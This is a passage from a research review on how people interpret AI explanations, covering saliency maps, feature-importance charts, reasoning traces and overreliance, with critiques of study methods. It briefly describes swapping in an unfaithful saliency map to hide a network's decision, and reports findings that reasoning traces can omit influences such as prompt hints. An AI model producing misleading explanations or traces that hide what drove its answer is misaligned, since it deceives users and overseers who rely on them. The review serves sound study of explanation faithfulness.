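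The priors came from the 41 people who saw no maps. For the drawings, 65 other participants marked the regions of each photograph that were important for the true label, and 72 did the same for the wrong label. The researchers averaged the results. Another 46 people then saw the photographs with the AI's maps and chose the label they thought the AI had given. The researchers fitted the theory's one adjustable number, λ, to these choices.

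When people were shown maps, they correctly predicted about 47% of the AI's mistakes, up from 33% without maps, but their success at predicting its right answers fell from 86% to 83%. The theory's figures for people shown maps were 45% and 84%, although its formula contains no information about which photographs the AI got wrong. The effect varied widely between maps, and 33 of the 89 made people's predictions worse. Across the photographs, people's accuracy in predicting the AI's answers had a correlation of 0.86 with the accuracy calculated from the theory.

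This correlation makes the theory look better tested than it is. The researchers had measured the priors directly, and these already differed greatly between photographs, so a model that did not use the maps would also have correlated with people's answers, perhaps strongly. The researchers also had not preregistered this analysis. A better test is to weaken the theory and see how much worse it predicts photographs not used to set λ. Yang and colleagues did this in three ways.

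| Weakened version | What it changes | Increase in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only | Ignores the map | 0.014 (p = 0.006) |
| L1 distance | Adds up the differences between the maps pixel by pixel, in place of cosine similarity | 0.005 (p = 0.02) |
| Beta distribution | Uses a likelihood that does not fall steadily as the maps become less similar | 0.015 (p = 0.003) |

The maps affected people's answers in a way the theory partly captures, and a likelihood of the wrong shape predicted those answers no better than ignoring the maps. But the version with the crude pixel count kept roughly two thirds of the advantage over the prior-only version. These results are decent evidence that people make some comparison of this kind, but weaker evidence that cosine similarity describes how they make it.

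The drawings are the weakest part of the study. For the true label, participants only had to draw around the object. For the wrong label, they had to draw around the regions they believed "the robot attended to", which is more a guess about the AI than a reason of their own. The researchers also discarded 95 of the 160 people who drew for the true label, because their outlines differed too much from the average. They took this as a sign of inattention, as a pilot study had suggested, but the rule would also remove an attentive person with unusual reasons. The stricter cut-off they had originally planned gave nearly the same results.

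The researchers predicted one group's average answer from another group's average drawing. They didn't compare anyone's predictions with that same person's drawings, so the experiment doesn't establish that individuals use their own reasons in the same way, though this is plausible.

### What the theory implies about unfaithful maps

If the theory holds, a map that resembles a person's own reasons for an answer will move her towards that answer, whether or not the map is faithful. Yang and colleagues did not test this prediction, which is an inference from their formula. The formula includes the image, the map and the drawings, but not how the AI reached its decision. The person can't see that process, so it can affect her only through the map.

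Suppose somebody wants to hide that the network classified the photograph as a quill, and replaces its map with one that highlights the toaster. The two similarities swap, and by the same calculation the viewer would be 96% sure that the network answered "toaster". All the maps in the experiment came from one method applied to the real network, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice something wrong with a substitute map.

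Unlike the experiment, most products show the AI's answer and leave the user to decide whether it is right. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) describes a similar comparison for that situation. A person who knows something about the subject estimates whether the AI's prediction is correct by checking how well the features highlighted in the explanation match what they know. If people do this, a familiar-looking explanation would make them accept an answer, not just guess it. The description is part of a theoretical argument, not an experimental finding.

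Comparing an AI's explanation with one's own also requires some knowledge. *Explanations are a Means to an End* points out that someone with no information about the subject or the AI has no basis for judging either the prediction or the explanation. The reader of the vaccine headline is close to this position, because she could not have explained the chemistry herself. Yang and colleagues think their framework could cover text and tables, using psychological research on similarity in those areas, but they tested only saliency maps over images. They also did not test experts. A radiologist would mark an X-ray very differently from a lay person, so the same map could shift their guesses about the AI in opposite directions. The participants' guesses also had no important consequences, whereas a physician deciding on treatment might compare more carefully, or might not have time to compare at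 all.

### When people have no reasons of their own

*CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied people who had little prior knowledge to project onto the AI. Participants predicted how an AI would classify items in a table, such as whether it would give a wine "Label 1" or "Label 2" based on five properties, including alcohol and pH. The researchers chose subjects unfamiliar to most people and hid what the labels meant. Some participants saw bars showing how much each property mattered, and others saw bars that also showed which label each property favoured.

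Twenty students thought aloud as they worked. Those who could see the direction of each bar roughly added up the bars and chose the label with the larger total, which they could do without judging the wine themselves. Of those who saw only importance, some recalled earlier wines with similar values for the most important properties. Others worked out the missing directions from earlier cases and then added up the bars. A few looked for patterns in the importance scores alone, such as whether one property was more important than another, and ignored how much alcohol the wine contained. One student gave up on the bars because "sometimes it was wrong anyway".

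Rawshan and colleagues turned these strategies into a computer model and fitted it to the choices of 335 people online. As in Yang and colleagues' theory, the influence of a comparison falls off exponentially with distance:

S = exp(−αd + A)

S is the weight of a remembered case, d its distance from the present one, α the person's sensitivity to distance, and A the strength of the memory, which fades over time. But here people compare the new case with earlier cases, rather than comparing the AI's explanation with one of their own. According to the fitted model, people ignored the importance bars in 22–35% of the sessions that displayed them.

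That estimate depends on how well the model identifies strategies from choices alone. The model matched individual choices better than three standard machine-learning methods, but on a measure that also penalises complexity, a small neural network did better for people who saw the directions (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better). The think-aloud sessions are therefore important supporting evidence, even though they involved only 20 students. Together, the two studies suggest that people compare an explanation with their own reasons when they have some, and otherwise rely on arithmetic, memory or guessing.

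### Filling in what the explanation leaves out

Jacovi and colleagues also assume that people understand an AI by analogy with themselves, but they are concerned with what recipients add to an explanation. They draw on psychological research into how people ordinarily explain one another's behaviour. In their main example, a self-driving car reads a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h because debris covers its camera. It drives at 50, hits a bump that it could not detect, and crashes into a wall. A full explanation has four parts:

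- A representation cause is something in the world that shaped what the AI took to be the case, such as the sign or the debris.
- The internal representation is what the AI took to be the case, here that the limit was 50.
- An external cause contributed to the outcome without affecting what the AI took to be the case. The bump is one.
- A contrast case is an alternative in which one of these had been different. With a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly.

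Most explanation methods provide only some of these parts, and recipients fill in the rest with what they would have had in mind themselves. Suppose a model rates the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and highlights "Mexican". The highlight gives a representation cause but not the representation. One reader may assume that the model treats the word as a nationality and would respond the same way to "Indian". Another may assume that it treats the word as a kind of food and would respond the same way to "fish". Even if the highlight is entirely faithful, at least one of them would be wrong about how the model rates the next review.

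Methods that report the representation leave a different gap, because they don't show what in the input produced it. Suppose a model classifies a cat as a carnivore, and the explanation is that it detected whiskers. If the cat in the photograph has whiskers, the viewer will naturally assume the model detected them. But it may have mistaken long blades of grass for whiskers, in which case it could make the same judgement about an animal that has none. Jacovi and colleagues find the same gap in written justifications. The sentence "because it has whiskers" doesn't identify what in the photograph led the model to that conclusion, and they suggest that ordinary prose may also encourage readers to think of the model as human.

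Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if it gives the recipient a coherent picture of the model, meaning one that further observations do not contradict. Faithfulness helps with this but is not strictly necessary. They therefore recommend letting people try new inputs, so that a viewer could remove the grass and see whether the answer changes. This is sensible advice, but their definition makes success depend on how hard somebody looks for contradictions. The physician who believes that the epilepsy model weighs blood counts has a coherent picture until she meets a patient for whom the weekday and the blood count suggest different predictions, and even then she may not notice. The paper leaves it to society or regulators to decide how much searching is enough.

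Their account is a conceptual analysis with imaginary recipients and no user study, so it can show where misunderstandings could arise but not how often they do. They also assume that people think of the AI as representing the world, but Rawshan and colleagues' students, who were adding up coloured bars, may not have thought about what the AI "saw" at all.

### Perception, comprehension and interpretation

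Both accounts take for granted that the recipient has read the map as its designer intended. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, start earlier. Their model, called CUE (Cognitive Understanding of Explanations), divides understanding into perception, comprehension and interpretation, and pairs each with a property of the explanation:

- Legibility supports perception, which means making out the parts of the display. Pale yellow patches on a white background would be hard to make out.
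- Readability supports comprehension, or grasping what the display conveys. A decision tree with more than 20 nested branches may be perfectly visible but too complicated to follow.
- Interpretability supports interpretation, in which the recipient works out why the model gave its output. "Model output reflects input patterns" is easy to see and to read but explains nothing.

For example, a person looking at a heatmap of a tench, a freshwater fish, notices a red area in the middle. She knows how heatmaps work, so she understands that red marks the influential pixels. If she also knows something about the images and the network, she may conclude that the network relied on the fish and not on its surroundings. In CUE, a person's goals and knowledge also affect where she looks and what she can conclude.

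Labarta and colleagues tested CUE with 455 people online, 78 of whom reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness. Each person saw 16 photographs with heatmaps, judged whether the AI's prediction was correct, and rated their confidence, effort and efficiency. The heatmaps used three colour schemes, including Cividis, which is designed for people with colour vision deficiency. The researchers used effort to measure perception, confidence to measure comprehension, and the judgements to measure interpretation.

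People judged 51.4% of the predictions correctly, close to chance, but their average confidence was 73%. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the colour schemes. Visually impaired participants reported more effort and less confidence than the others but were about as accurate. These gaps in effort and confidence were wider with the cividis scheme than with an ordinary blue-white-red one. But the wider gaps had larger p-values, which suggests that they are based on fewer ratings, so the study is a poor basis for ranking the schemes.

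Labarta and colleagues' conclusion that the results validate CUE is too strong. If difficulties in perception carry over into comprehension and then interpretation, people who struggle to see the heatmap should also make worse judgements. They didn't, but participants with unimpaired vision were barely better than chance, so there was little room to do worse. The lower confidence is also ambiguous, because people with impaired vision may be less confident in any visual task, even if they understood the heatmap just as well. The experiment shows that people's experience of an explanation can differ while their performance stays the same, but it does little to test whether understanding passes through three stages.

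Research on highlighted text better supports the distinction between what a display contains and what people take from it. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) reports that features such as word length affect how important people think a highlighted word is. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduces the effect even with random scores.

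### What the accounts predict

The three accounts concern different parts of the process, so they overlap less than they seem to. The table shows what each implies in four situations. Yang and colleagues' experiment tested the first entry under their name for maps from a real network. The other entries are inferences from the accounts.

| Situation | Yang and colleagues | Jacovi and colleagues | CUE |
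|---|---|---|---|
| The map resembles the one a person would draw for an answer | She moves towards that answer | She assumes that the AI made of the region what she makes of it | No specific prediction |
| The same map appears in clearer colours | No change, because the values in the map are the same | No change, because the same parts are missing | Less effort, and better understanding if the colours were the obstacle |
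| The display names the alternative answers | The inference depends on which alternatives it names | She has less to guess about the contrast | No specific prediction |
| The person predicts the AI's answer to a new input | No prediction from the earlier map | She errs where the AI's representation differs from the one she assumed | She does well if all three steps succeeded |

The third row matters for interpreting Yang and colleagues' results because their participants always knew the two possible answers, whereas saliency maps normally come without alternatives. If the alternatives were "quill" and "feather duster", with equal priors, similarities of 0.8 and 0.7, and λ = 4, the map that raised belief in "quill" to 83% would raise it only from 50% to about 60%. A user who sees a map with no alternatives has to imagine them, and two users who imagine different ones may draw different conclusions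 from the same map.

In the last row, a faithful explanation could mislead a reader without anyone noticing. A reader who sees "Mexican" highlighted may correctly infer that the model rated the review as positive, and a test like the one Yang and colleagues used would count this as a success. To find out what she believes about the model, a researcher would also have to ask her how the model would rate "Best Indian I've ever had!" and "Best fish I've ever had!".

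## What people wrongly read into explanations and reasoning traces

A reader who generalises from the highlighted "Mexican" to other restaurant reviews is using an explanation to answer a question it doesn't cover. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people for *Explanation Navigator* and found that they mostly read the displayed information correctly. When a question went beyond that information, they rarely noticed, and they answered from their own assumptions about how the explanation worked.

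### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

The participants had no training in machine learning, but all had applied for a credit card before. They considered the case of "Alex", who wanted a higher limit on his card and whose application a neural network had scored at 31. Xuan and colleagues showed them three explanations of this score, one at a time:

- Importance bars, calculated with a method based on Shapley values, show how far each of Alex's current values raised or lowered his score.
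- A counterfactual gives the smallest set of changes that would have produced a better score.
- Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves plot how Alex's score would move if one feature changed and all the others stayed the same.

The interviewers asked the same four questions about each explanation, although no single explanation answers all four. They asked which three features affected Alex's score most, whether a particular value raised or lowered the score, which way the score would move if that value increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50.

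| Explanation | What it does answer | What participants also took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Importance bars | Which features mattered most to this score, and whether each raised or lowered it | Which way the score would move if a value increased (4 of 9); what Alex should change (3 of 9) |
| Counterfactual | What Alex could change | That the features to be changed had mattered most (7 of 9); whether a current value had raised or lowered the score (4 of 9) |
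| ICE curves | Which way the score would move, and what Alex could change | Which features had mattered most (9 of 9); whether a current value had raised or lowered the score (6 of 9); how other applicants' scores would move (9 of 9) |

Like the refused loan applicant, one participant took the explanation as advice. They reasoned from the bars that three features "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them". But a high value can also lower a score. If Alex has too many loans, the bar for loans will be negative, and taking out another would make things worse.

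Another participant thought that the on-time payment rate had affected the result most because it had the steepest curve. A simple model with invented numbers shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose the score rises by 2 for every percentage point of on-time payments and falls by 1 for every loan. If the bars compare Alex with an average applicant, then:

- contribution = effect of one unit × (Alex's value − average value)

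Alex pays on time 90% of the time, which is the average, and has eight loans, while the average is three. His payments contribute 2 × (90 − 90) = 0 and his loans contribute −1 × (8 − 3) = −5. The curve for payments is steeper, but the loans account for the whole gap between Alex's score and the average score.

All nine participants also expected Alex's curves to hold for other applicants. They would in the simple model, because another loan lowers everyone's score by one point. In a neural network, the effect of another loan can depend on the payment rate, so the curve may fall for Alex and stay flat for someone else. Participants also added up changes from separate curves to work out how Alex could reach 50. Xuan and colleagues seem to accept this inference, but it is reliable only if the features don't interact.

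None of the three explanations supports conclusions about Alex's finances outside the model, either. A correct curve might show that closing two loans would raise his score, but it would not show that closing them would make him more likely to repay. The network may have learned only that people with many loans tend to have other difficulties.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, after the software term for a component that hides complicated details the user turns out to need. A steep curve doesn't mean that a feature is important, but people have to know how the curve was made to realize this, and the curve doesn't show that. Whether an explanation is leaky therefore depends on the question. For example, the bars are adequate for someone who only wants to know what lowered Alex's score.

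Xuan and colleagues describe earlier research that found similar mistakes. Chromik and colleagues (2021) found that users generalized from the importance of features in a single case to the model's overall behavior. They connected this with the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe that they understand how something works in more detail than they do. For example, people may feel sure they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. A simplified explanation of one decision can give people the same feeling about a model. Technical training doesn't seem to reliably prevent such mistakes, since Kaur and colleagues (2020) found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists.

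### Correcting the conclusion

Providing the missing information doesn't always correct a misreading. Xuan and colleagues next showed their nine participants all three explanations side by side. Together, these contained the information needed to answer every question. Many participants stuck with the explanation they liked best and used the others to confirm what they already thought. One had inferred from the curves which features mattered most, saw that the bars roughly agreed, and took this as proof that the curves were a good way to judge importance. Another couldn't make sense of the bars and ignored them.

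A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably correct the misreadings either. After reading about importance bars, one participant still believed that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones. The chatbot had given the right information without explaining what was wrong with the participant's earlier inference.

The researchers therefore built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that handles a question in four steps:

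1. It identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on screen can answer that, using a prepared description of what each kind of explanation shows, how it works and what it can't establish.
3. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot replies with the reason.
4. It then displays another explanation that can answer it.

A language model interprets the questions and writes the replies, but ordinary programs calculate the explanations, so the language model doesn't make up the numbers.

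In an online study with 316 people, one group saw only an explanation with a short note about what it showed. A second group could also question a version of the chatbot that stopped after step 3, and a third used the full Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The explanation didn't contain the answers to six of the questions, so the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave that response to those six.

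| | Explanation only | Told about the limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance bars | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The left-hand column suggests that politeness alone does not explain the interviewees' guesses. Interviewees may feel obliged to answer whatever they are asked, but the online participants could choose "cannot tell", and those who saw only the curves still did not choose it on about five of the six unanswerable questions.

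With the Navigator, people also scored higher on the four answerable questions, where "cannot tell" was the wrong response. Their scores rose from 67.6% to 80.4% with the bars and by 13.4 percentage points with the curves. So people seem to have learned the limits of the explanations, rather than merely becoming more willing to say "cannot tell".

It is less clear how much they learned in general, because the Navigator's prepared descriptions included the misreadings from the interviews, and the test asked about the same kinds of misreading a few minutes later. Participants with a chatbot also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those without one, so part of the gain may come from the extra time with the explanations. The comparison between the two chatbot groups is more convincing because they took almost equally long. It suggests that people give up a wrong inference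 more readily when they can see where the right answer comes from. However, no online group used the earlier chatbot, so the evidence that showing a better explanation is not enough by itself comes from the nine interviews.

### Feeling that one understands

The Navigator's users recognised far more of the unanswerable questions, but they didn't rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand than other people did. People who saw only the curves apparently felt little difficulty while drawing conclusions that the curves didn't support. Among people shown importance bars, those who learned about the limits but got no alternative explanation rated the bars as less detailed than the other groups did. Knowing what the bars leave out is useful, but a designer who went by satisfaction ratings would count the lower rating against the chatbot.

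*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) collected only such ratings of understanding. Its 128 participants saw seven charts of the kind used to explain AI systems, including importance bars, curves and a heatmap of a circuit board. They saw each chart once alone and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, that explained how to read the chart and what it meant in this case. They then rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model behind the chart worked and one about trusting its prediction.

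Average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the text, and trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose for all seven charts, and it rose most among people with little previous experience of them. But the study did not test what participants had understood. Someone who mistakenly believed that steep curves mark important features could still have given the top rating. Schuff and colleagues found almost no link between how well people felt they could predict a program and how well they actually predicted it, so these ratings may be a poor guide to actual understanding.

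In an analysis by Truss and colleagues, perceived understanding statistically accounted for 0.24 points of the roughly 0.26-point gain in trust. People may have trusted the predictions more because they felt they understood the model, but a fluent text could also simply have made them answer both questions more favourably. The researchers acknowledge that they could neither vary understanding separately nor measure it objectively.

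The researchers also prompted GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, in addition to help with reading the charts. The text for the circuit board mentioned that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93% in an earlier study. That gives people a reason to trust the system even if they can't read the heatmap. The experiment supports the claim that these texts make people feel better informed and more trusting, but it doesn't show whether those feelings are justified.

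### Which sentence led to which

A reasoning trace seems less likely to mislead in this way because it is in plain English and appears to show every step. A 2025 experiment tested whether people could tell which sentences in a trace had influenced later ones. The traces came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, working on grade-school arithmetic problems from GSM8K.

The researchers counted a target sentence in a trace as dependent on an earlier sentence if removing only that earlier sentence would lead the model to write a significantly different target sentence. They called the earlier sentence crucial. Each of the 50 questions offered four earlier sentences, only one of which was crucial. The 80 participants also got a hint, the opening words of what the model would have written without the crucial sentence.

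One question was about a dance class of 20 students. Of these, 20% take contemporary dance, 25% of the remainder take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The target sentence is "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4", and the options are:

- A: the total number of students is 20.
- B: 0.20 times 20 is 4.
- C: that leaves 20 − 4 = 16 students.
- D: "Let me calculate 25% of 16."

The hint shows that without the crucial sentence, the model would have begun "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25...". The answer, D, was also the most popular choice.

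People did much worse on most questions. They averaged 29.0%, when guessing would give 25%, and the best participant got 48%. With 80 people answering 50 questions each, the four-point advantage is unlikely to be luck, but it is very small. People with a background in science or technology did no better than others (28% and 30%), and neither did those who had seen reasoning traces before. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds per question, and taking longer didn't help. The scores they expected didn't predict the scores they got.

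But participants were not guessing at random, because at least half of them chose the same sentence on 25 of the 50 questions. That sentence was the crucial one on only 40% of those 25 questions. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, but 42% of 25 is not a whole number.) For Qwen3-32B, participants scored 20.9%, which is worse than guessing, so something drew them towards the wrong sentences. For DeepSeek-R1, they scored 37.8%.

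The dance class suggests what that something might be. C looks essential to a person doing the sum because it produces the 16. But D repeats the 16, so the model can continue without C. Removing D changes the next sentence, but apparently only from dividing by 4 to multiplying by 0.25, which gives the same result. So a sentence can count as crucial in the experiment because it affects how the model words a calculation, while the sentence that supplies a necessary number does not. Someone who chose C would have understood the arithmetic but misjudged the effect of deleting a sentence.

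### How much the experiment shows

The researchers conclude that people's reading of a trace fundamentally diverges from the model's process, and that models use language in a way that is foreign to us. The first conclusion is fair if "process" means which sentences affect the next one. The second needs a comparison with solutions written by people, who also repeat themselves. Deleting one line of a pupil's homework might change the next line just as little.

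The study also used only easy arithmetic questions and two models, and the 17-point difference between the models shows how much the result can vary. The turning points might or might not be easier to spot on a hard problem, where the model has to discover something along the way.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, provide some evidence on this, using a different measure. They ask how much a step in a trace changes the probability of the model's final answer:

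- advantage of a step = P(same final answer, continuing from just after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing from just before it)

To estimate the two probabilities, they had the model continue from each point 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one trace for a geometry problem, the model writes twice, in nearly the same words, that it may have made a mistake. The probability doesn't change the first time, but the second time the model finds a wrong sign in a point's position and the probability rises from about 52% to 94%.

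Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they can be confident that it changes the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps met this standard in traces from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, with its longer "thinking" mode off. Other language models asked to pick out these steps from the text did better than chance, but still very poorly. The best scored about one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained specially for the task reached roughly half that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10–20% of it when the answer was right.

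These readers were language models, so the result doesn't establish how well people would do. It does suggest that careful reading has a limit, because the text may not contain enough information about which steps mattered. It also extends the problem from easy sums to competition mathematics, though mostly for small models.

The same research shows why easy arithmetic is an awkward place to look for important steps, because traces for GSM8K problems were less likely than traces for hard competition problems to contain any. Du and colleagues point out that a logically necessary step can still have no advantage if the model would have reached the answer from any point anyway. The line about the 16 remaining students is much like such a step, although the 2025 experiment measured effects on the next sentence and Du and colleagues measured effects on the final answer.

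Traces can also leave out influences on the answer. According to Du and colleagues, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found models adopting answers hinted at in the prompt without mentioning the hint, and Boppana and colleagues (2026) found models still producing steps long after they had settled on an answer. However, Emmons and colleagues (2025) observed that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to reach its answer.

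Readers can find a mistake in a trace even when they can't tell which sentences influenced which. Noticing that 20 − 4 isn't 15, for example, takes only arithmetic. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested both abilities with the same 50 people. Participants found the planted error in 95.5% of faulty plain step-by-step traces, but often disagreed about which steps were important.

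The researchers measured this disagreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They compared six formats, including plain steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a problem broken into smaller ones. Alpha was between 0.11 and 0.37 for the step that led most directly to the answer. For the step that supplied an important supporting fact, alpha was only 0.07 with plain steps, even though people chose that format most often as the easiest to follow step by step. Formats designed to show a plan helped people notice changes of approach, but about two in five people still missed them.

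In the 2025 experiment, by contrast, half the questions produced a shared favourite. Participants in that experiment had four options and a hint, whereas Lim and colleagues let people choose any step in a trace, or answer "none" or "not sure". Each person in Lim and colleagues' study also judged only one problem for this part, so the alphas are rough. Still, if two readers disagree about which step the argument depended on most, at least one of them has probably misjudged it.

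### The traces people like, and the ones models produce

The results are more encouraging when people rate how understandable traces are, but the wrong traces do well. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had separate groups of 25 people rate four kinds of trace for questions about when events happened. The first was the raw output of DeepSeek-R1. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the second and third, which were short summaries of the raw traces and explanations of the answers. For the fourth, a program picked out the relevant facts from the passage and set them out correctly.

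On a scale from 1 to 5, raw traces scored 3.46 for "I understood the reasoning followed by the model", summaries scored 4.55, explanations 4.27 and the program's traces 4.56. People also found raw traces by far the most demanding and frustrating to read. However, when Bhambri and colleagues trained four smaller models on each kind of trace, three of them answered most accurately after training on the raw traces.

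DeepSeek-R1 had produced only the raw traces on the way to its answers. Yet the program's traces scored highest of any kind, at 4.86, for helping people understand why the model had concluded what it did, although they did not come from any language model's reasoning. People were judging whether the text was a good argument for the answer. For the study's "faithfulness" rating, they judged whether the reasoning had gaps and agreed with the facts in the passage, not whether it matched how the model worked.

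People gave these ratings after five examples, so the ratings don't show how well anyone would have predicted the model or caught its errors. But they are a reason to be cautious about showing summaries in place of raw traces, because a reader can feel that she has followed the model's reasoning when she has read a tidier text by a different model.

Raw traces can also make it hard to find where an answer went wrong. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine people with extensive experience of reasoning models, who worked through a trace containing errors and described how they had searched it. One first considered whether the model's plan was reasonable, another went to the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for mistakes where the model kept repeating itself. Several lost track of the reasoning when the model corrected itself or branched off,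 and four reported that they couldn't trace premises to conclusions. To check a claim, they searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

Chen and colleagues built a tool to help with this. It breaks a trace into steps, maps which steps depend on which others, looks up factual claims online and tests the logic with a separate program. The researchers report that it helped 16 people they interviewed understand traces and find errors. However, a language model infers each step's premises from the text, so the map may show a connection that makes sense to a reader but had no influence on the model that wrote the trace. The tool also flags a factual claim as an error if sources conflict or if it finds no sources, so the user still has to decide which warnings to believe.

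The survey had only nine respondents, so it can't show which way of searching works best. Du and colleagues' results offer some support for looking where the model expresses uncertainty. In Qwen3-1.7B's correct answers with thinking mode off, steps that expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work were the most likely to be consequential. In its wrong answers, the step that stated the final answer was the most likely to be, which suggests that the model often made up a wrong answer at the end. A reader who checked only the plan and key assumptions in such a trace, and found them sound, would accept it.

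## When people check an explanation and when they take it on trust

The experienced users in Chen and colleagues' survey were looking for errors in a trace. Most people who receive an explanation just want the answer that comes with it. Some read the explanation closely, some skim it, and some only notice that it is there. How closely they read matters for deception, because people can't notice a flaw in a part they didn't read.

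### Reasons that carry no information

In the classic experiment on this, which did not involve AI, an experimenter approached people at a university photocopier and asked to go first. The psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz reported the results in 1978. The experimenter had either five or twenty pages to copy, and gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or a placebic one ("because I have to make copies"). The placebic reason adds no information, since anyone asking to use a photocopier wants to make copies. The table shows how many people agreed.

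| | Five pages | Twenty pages |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% | 24% |
| Empty reason | 93% | 24% |
| Real reason | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked about as well as the real one when the request was for five pages, but no better than giving no reason when it was for twenty. Langer and colleagues concluded that people handle small requests "mindlessly", meaning they notice that a reason was given and comply without taking in what it is. People listen to the reason when the request is more demanding. The experiment had 120 people in six conditions, so each percentage is based on only about 20 people, and the near-tie between 93% and 94% is less exact than it looks.

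In 1985 Valerie Folkes challenged the view that people ignore the content of a reason when the favour is small. In her experiments people agreed more readily when the reason was beyond the asker's control, such as feeling ill, than when it was a matter of choice, such as not wanting to wait, so they must have taken in what the asker said. The people at the photocopier may therefore have noticed that "I have to make copies" explained nothing, and agreed because five pages weren't worth an argument. Most experiments with AI have the same ambiguity. A person who accepts a poor explanation may not have read it, or may have read it and decided that the matter was too minor to pursue.

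In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations of AI advice, using a prototype that gave nutrition recommendations. Thirty people, in three groups, received recommendations with no explanation, an empty one or a real one. The empty explanations raised trust nearly as much as the real ones. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues compare this result to the photocopier experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). But each group had only about ten people, and they rated their trust in advice about food, a minor matter that is closer to the photocopier experiment's request to copy five pages than to its request to copy twenty.

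*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people followed AI advice significantly more often when it came with explanations, even if the explanations had random content.

### Two routes to persuasion

In the 1980s Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of persuasion that could accommodate both Langer's result and Folkes's. They proposed that a message can change someone's mind by two routes. On the central route, people evaluate the arguments. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues that are easier to judge, such as how confident or expert the source seems, or how long the message is. People take the central route if they are both motivated and able to think about the arguments, and otherwise they rely on the cues.

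In one of their experiments, with Rachel Goldman, students heard a proposal that their university should introduce a compulsory final exam. Some believed it would apply to them, and others believed it would start years after they had left. The students who expected to take the exam were influenced mainly by the strength of the arguments. The others were influenced more by whether the proposal came from an expert.

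The theory predicts that when people have little at stake, a long, confident AI explanation will impress them about as much whether it is true or false. As the stakes rise, the quality of the reasons should matter more, provided that people know enough to judge it. The photocopier results fit this pattern. The real reason worked almost no better than the empty one when the request was for five pages, but 18 points better when it was for twenty. Eiband and colleagues' experiment tested only the low-stakes half of the prediction. To test the rest, researchers would have to attach good and bad explanations to the same answers and vary the stakes.

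Even careful readers can accept a false explanation. The reader of the vaccine headline could follow the argument about carbon monoxide closely and find nothing wrong, because the fault is in a premise she can't check. Petty and Cacioppo also held that attitudes formed by careful thought last longer than those formed from cues. If that applies here, a false explanation that people accept after careful reading could do more lasting harm than one they accept at a glance.

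### Weighing the cost of checking

The two-route account does not specify how much motivation people need to check an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people who overrely on AI are making a choice, perhaps unconsciously, rather than helplessly following a bias. In their view, people accept the AI's answer when engaging with the task takes more effort than it seems to be worth.

The paper makes the argument in words, but a simple inequality captures most of it. Let q be the chance, in a person's own estimate, that the AI is wrong, v the value to her of a correct answer, and c the cost of checking. If checking always reveals the right answer, it pays when:

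q × v > c

Suppose she values her time at 20 cents a minute, the rate that most of Vasconcelos and colleagues' participants earned. The AI is wrong one time in five, and a correct answer earns a bonus of 50 cents, so checking is worth 10 cents to her. If she needs two minutes to solve the problem herself, checking costs 40 cents and she should accept the AI's answer. If an explanation lets her check in 15 seconds, checking costs 5 cents and she should do it (both times are invented). With a bonus of one cent, checking is worth only a fifth of a cent, so she shouldn't check even with the explanation. The inequality also implies that people will check a more accurate AI less, because q is smaller, so they are more likely to miss the errors it still makes.

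Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in a maze task with 731 people and a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to pick the real one. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted a path to that exit, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25, and hard ones 50 by 50.

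The table gives the estimates from their statistical models. A positive number means that people accepted more wrong suggestions in the condition named first.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Medium v. easy maze, no explanation | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Easy maze: no explanation v. highlighted path | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium maze: no explanation v. highlighted path | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
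| Hard maze: no explanation v. highlighted path | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
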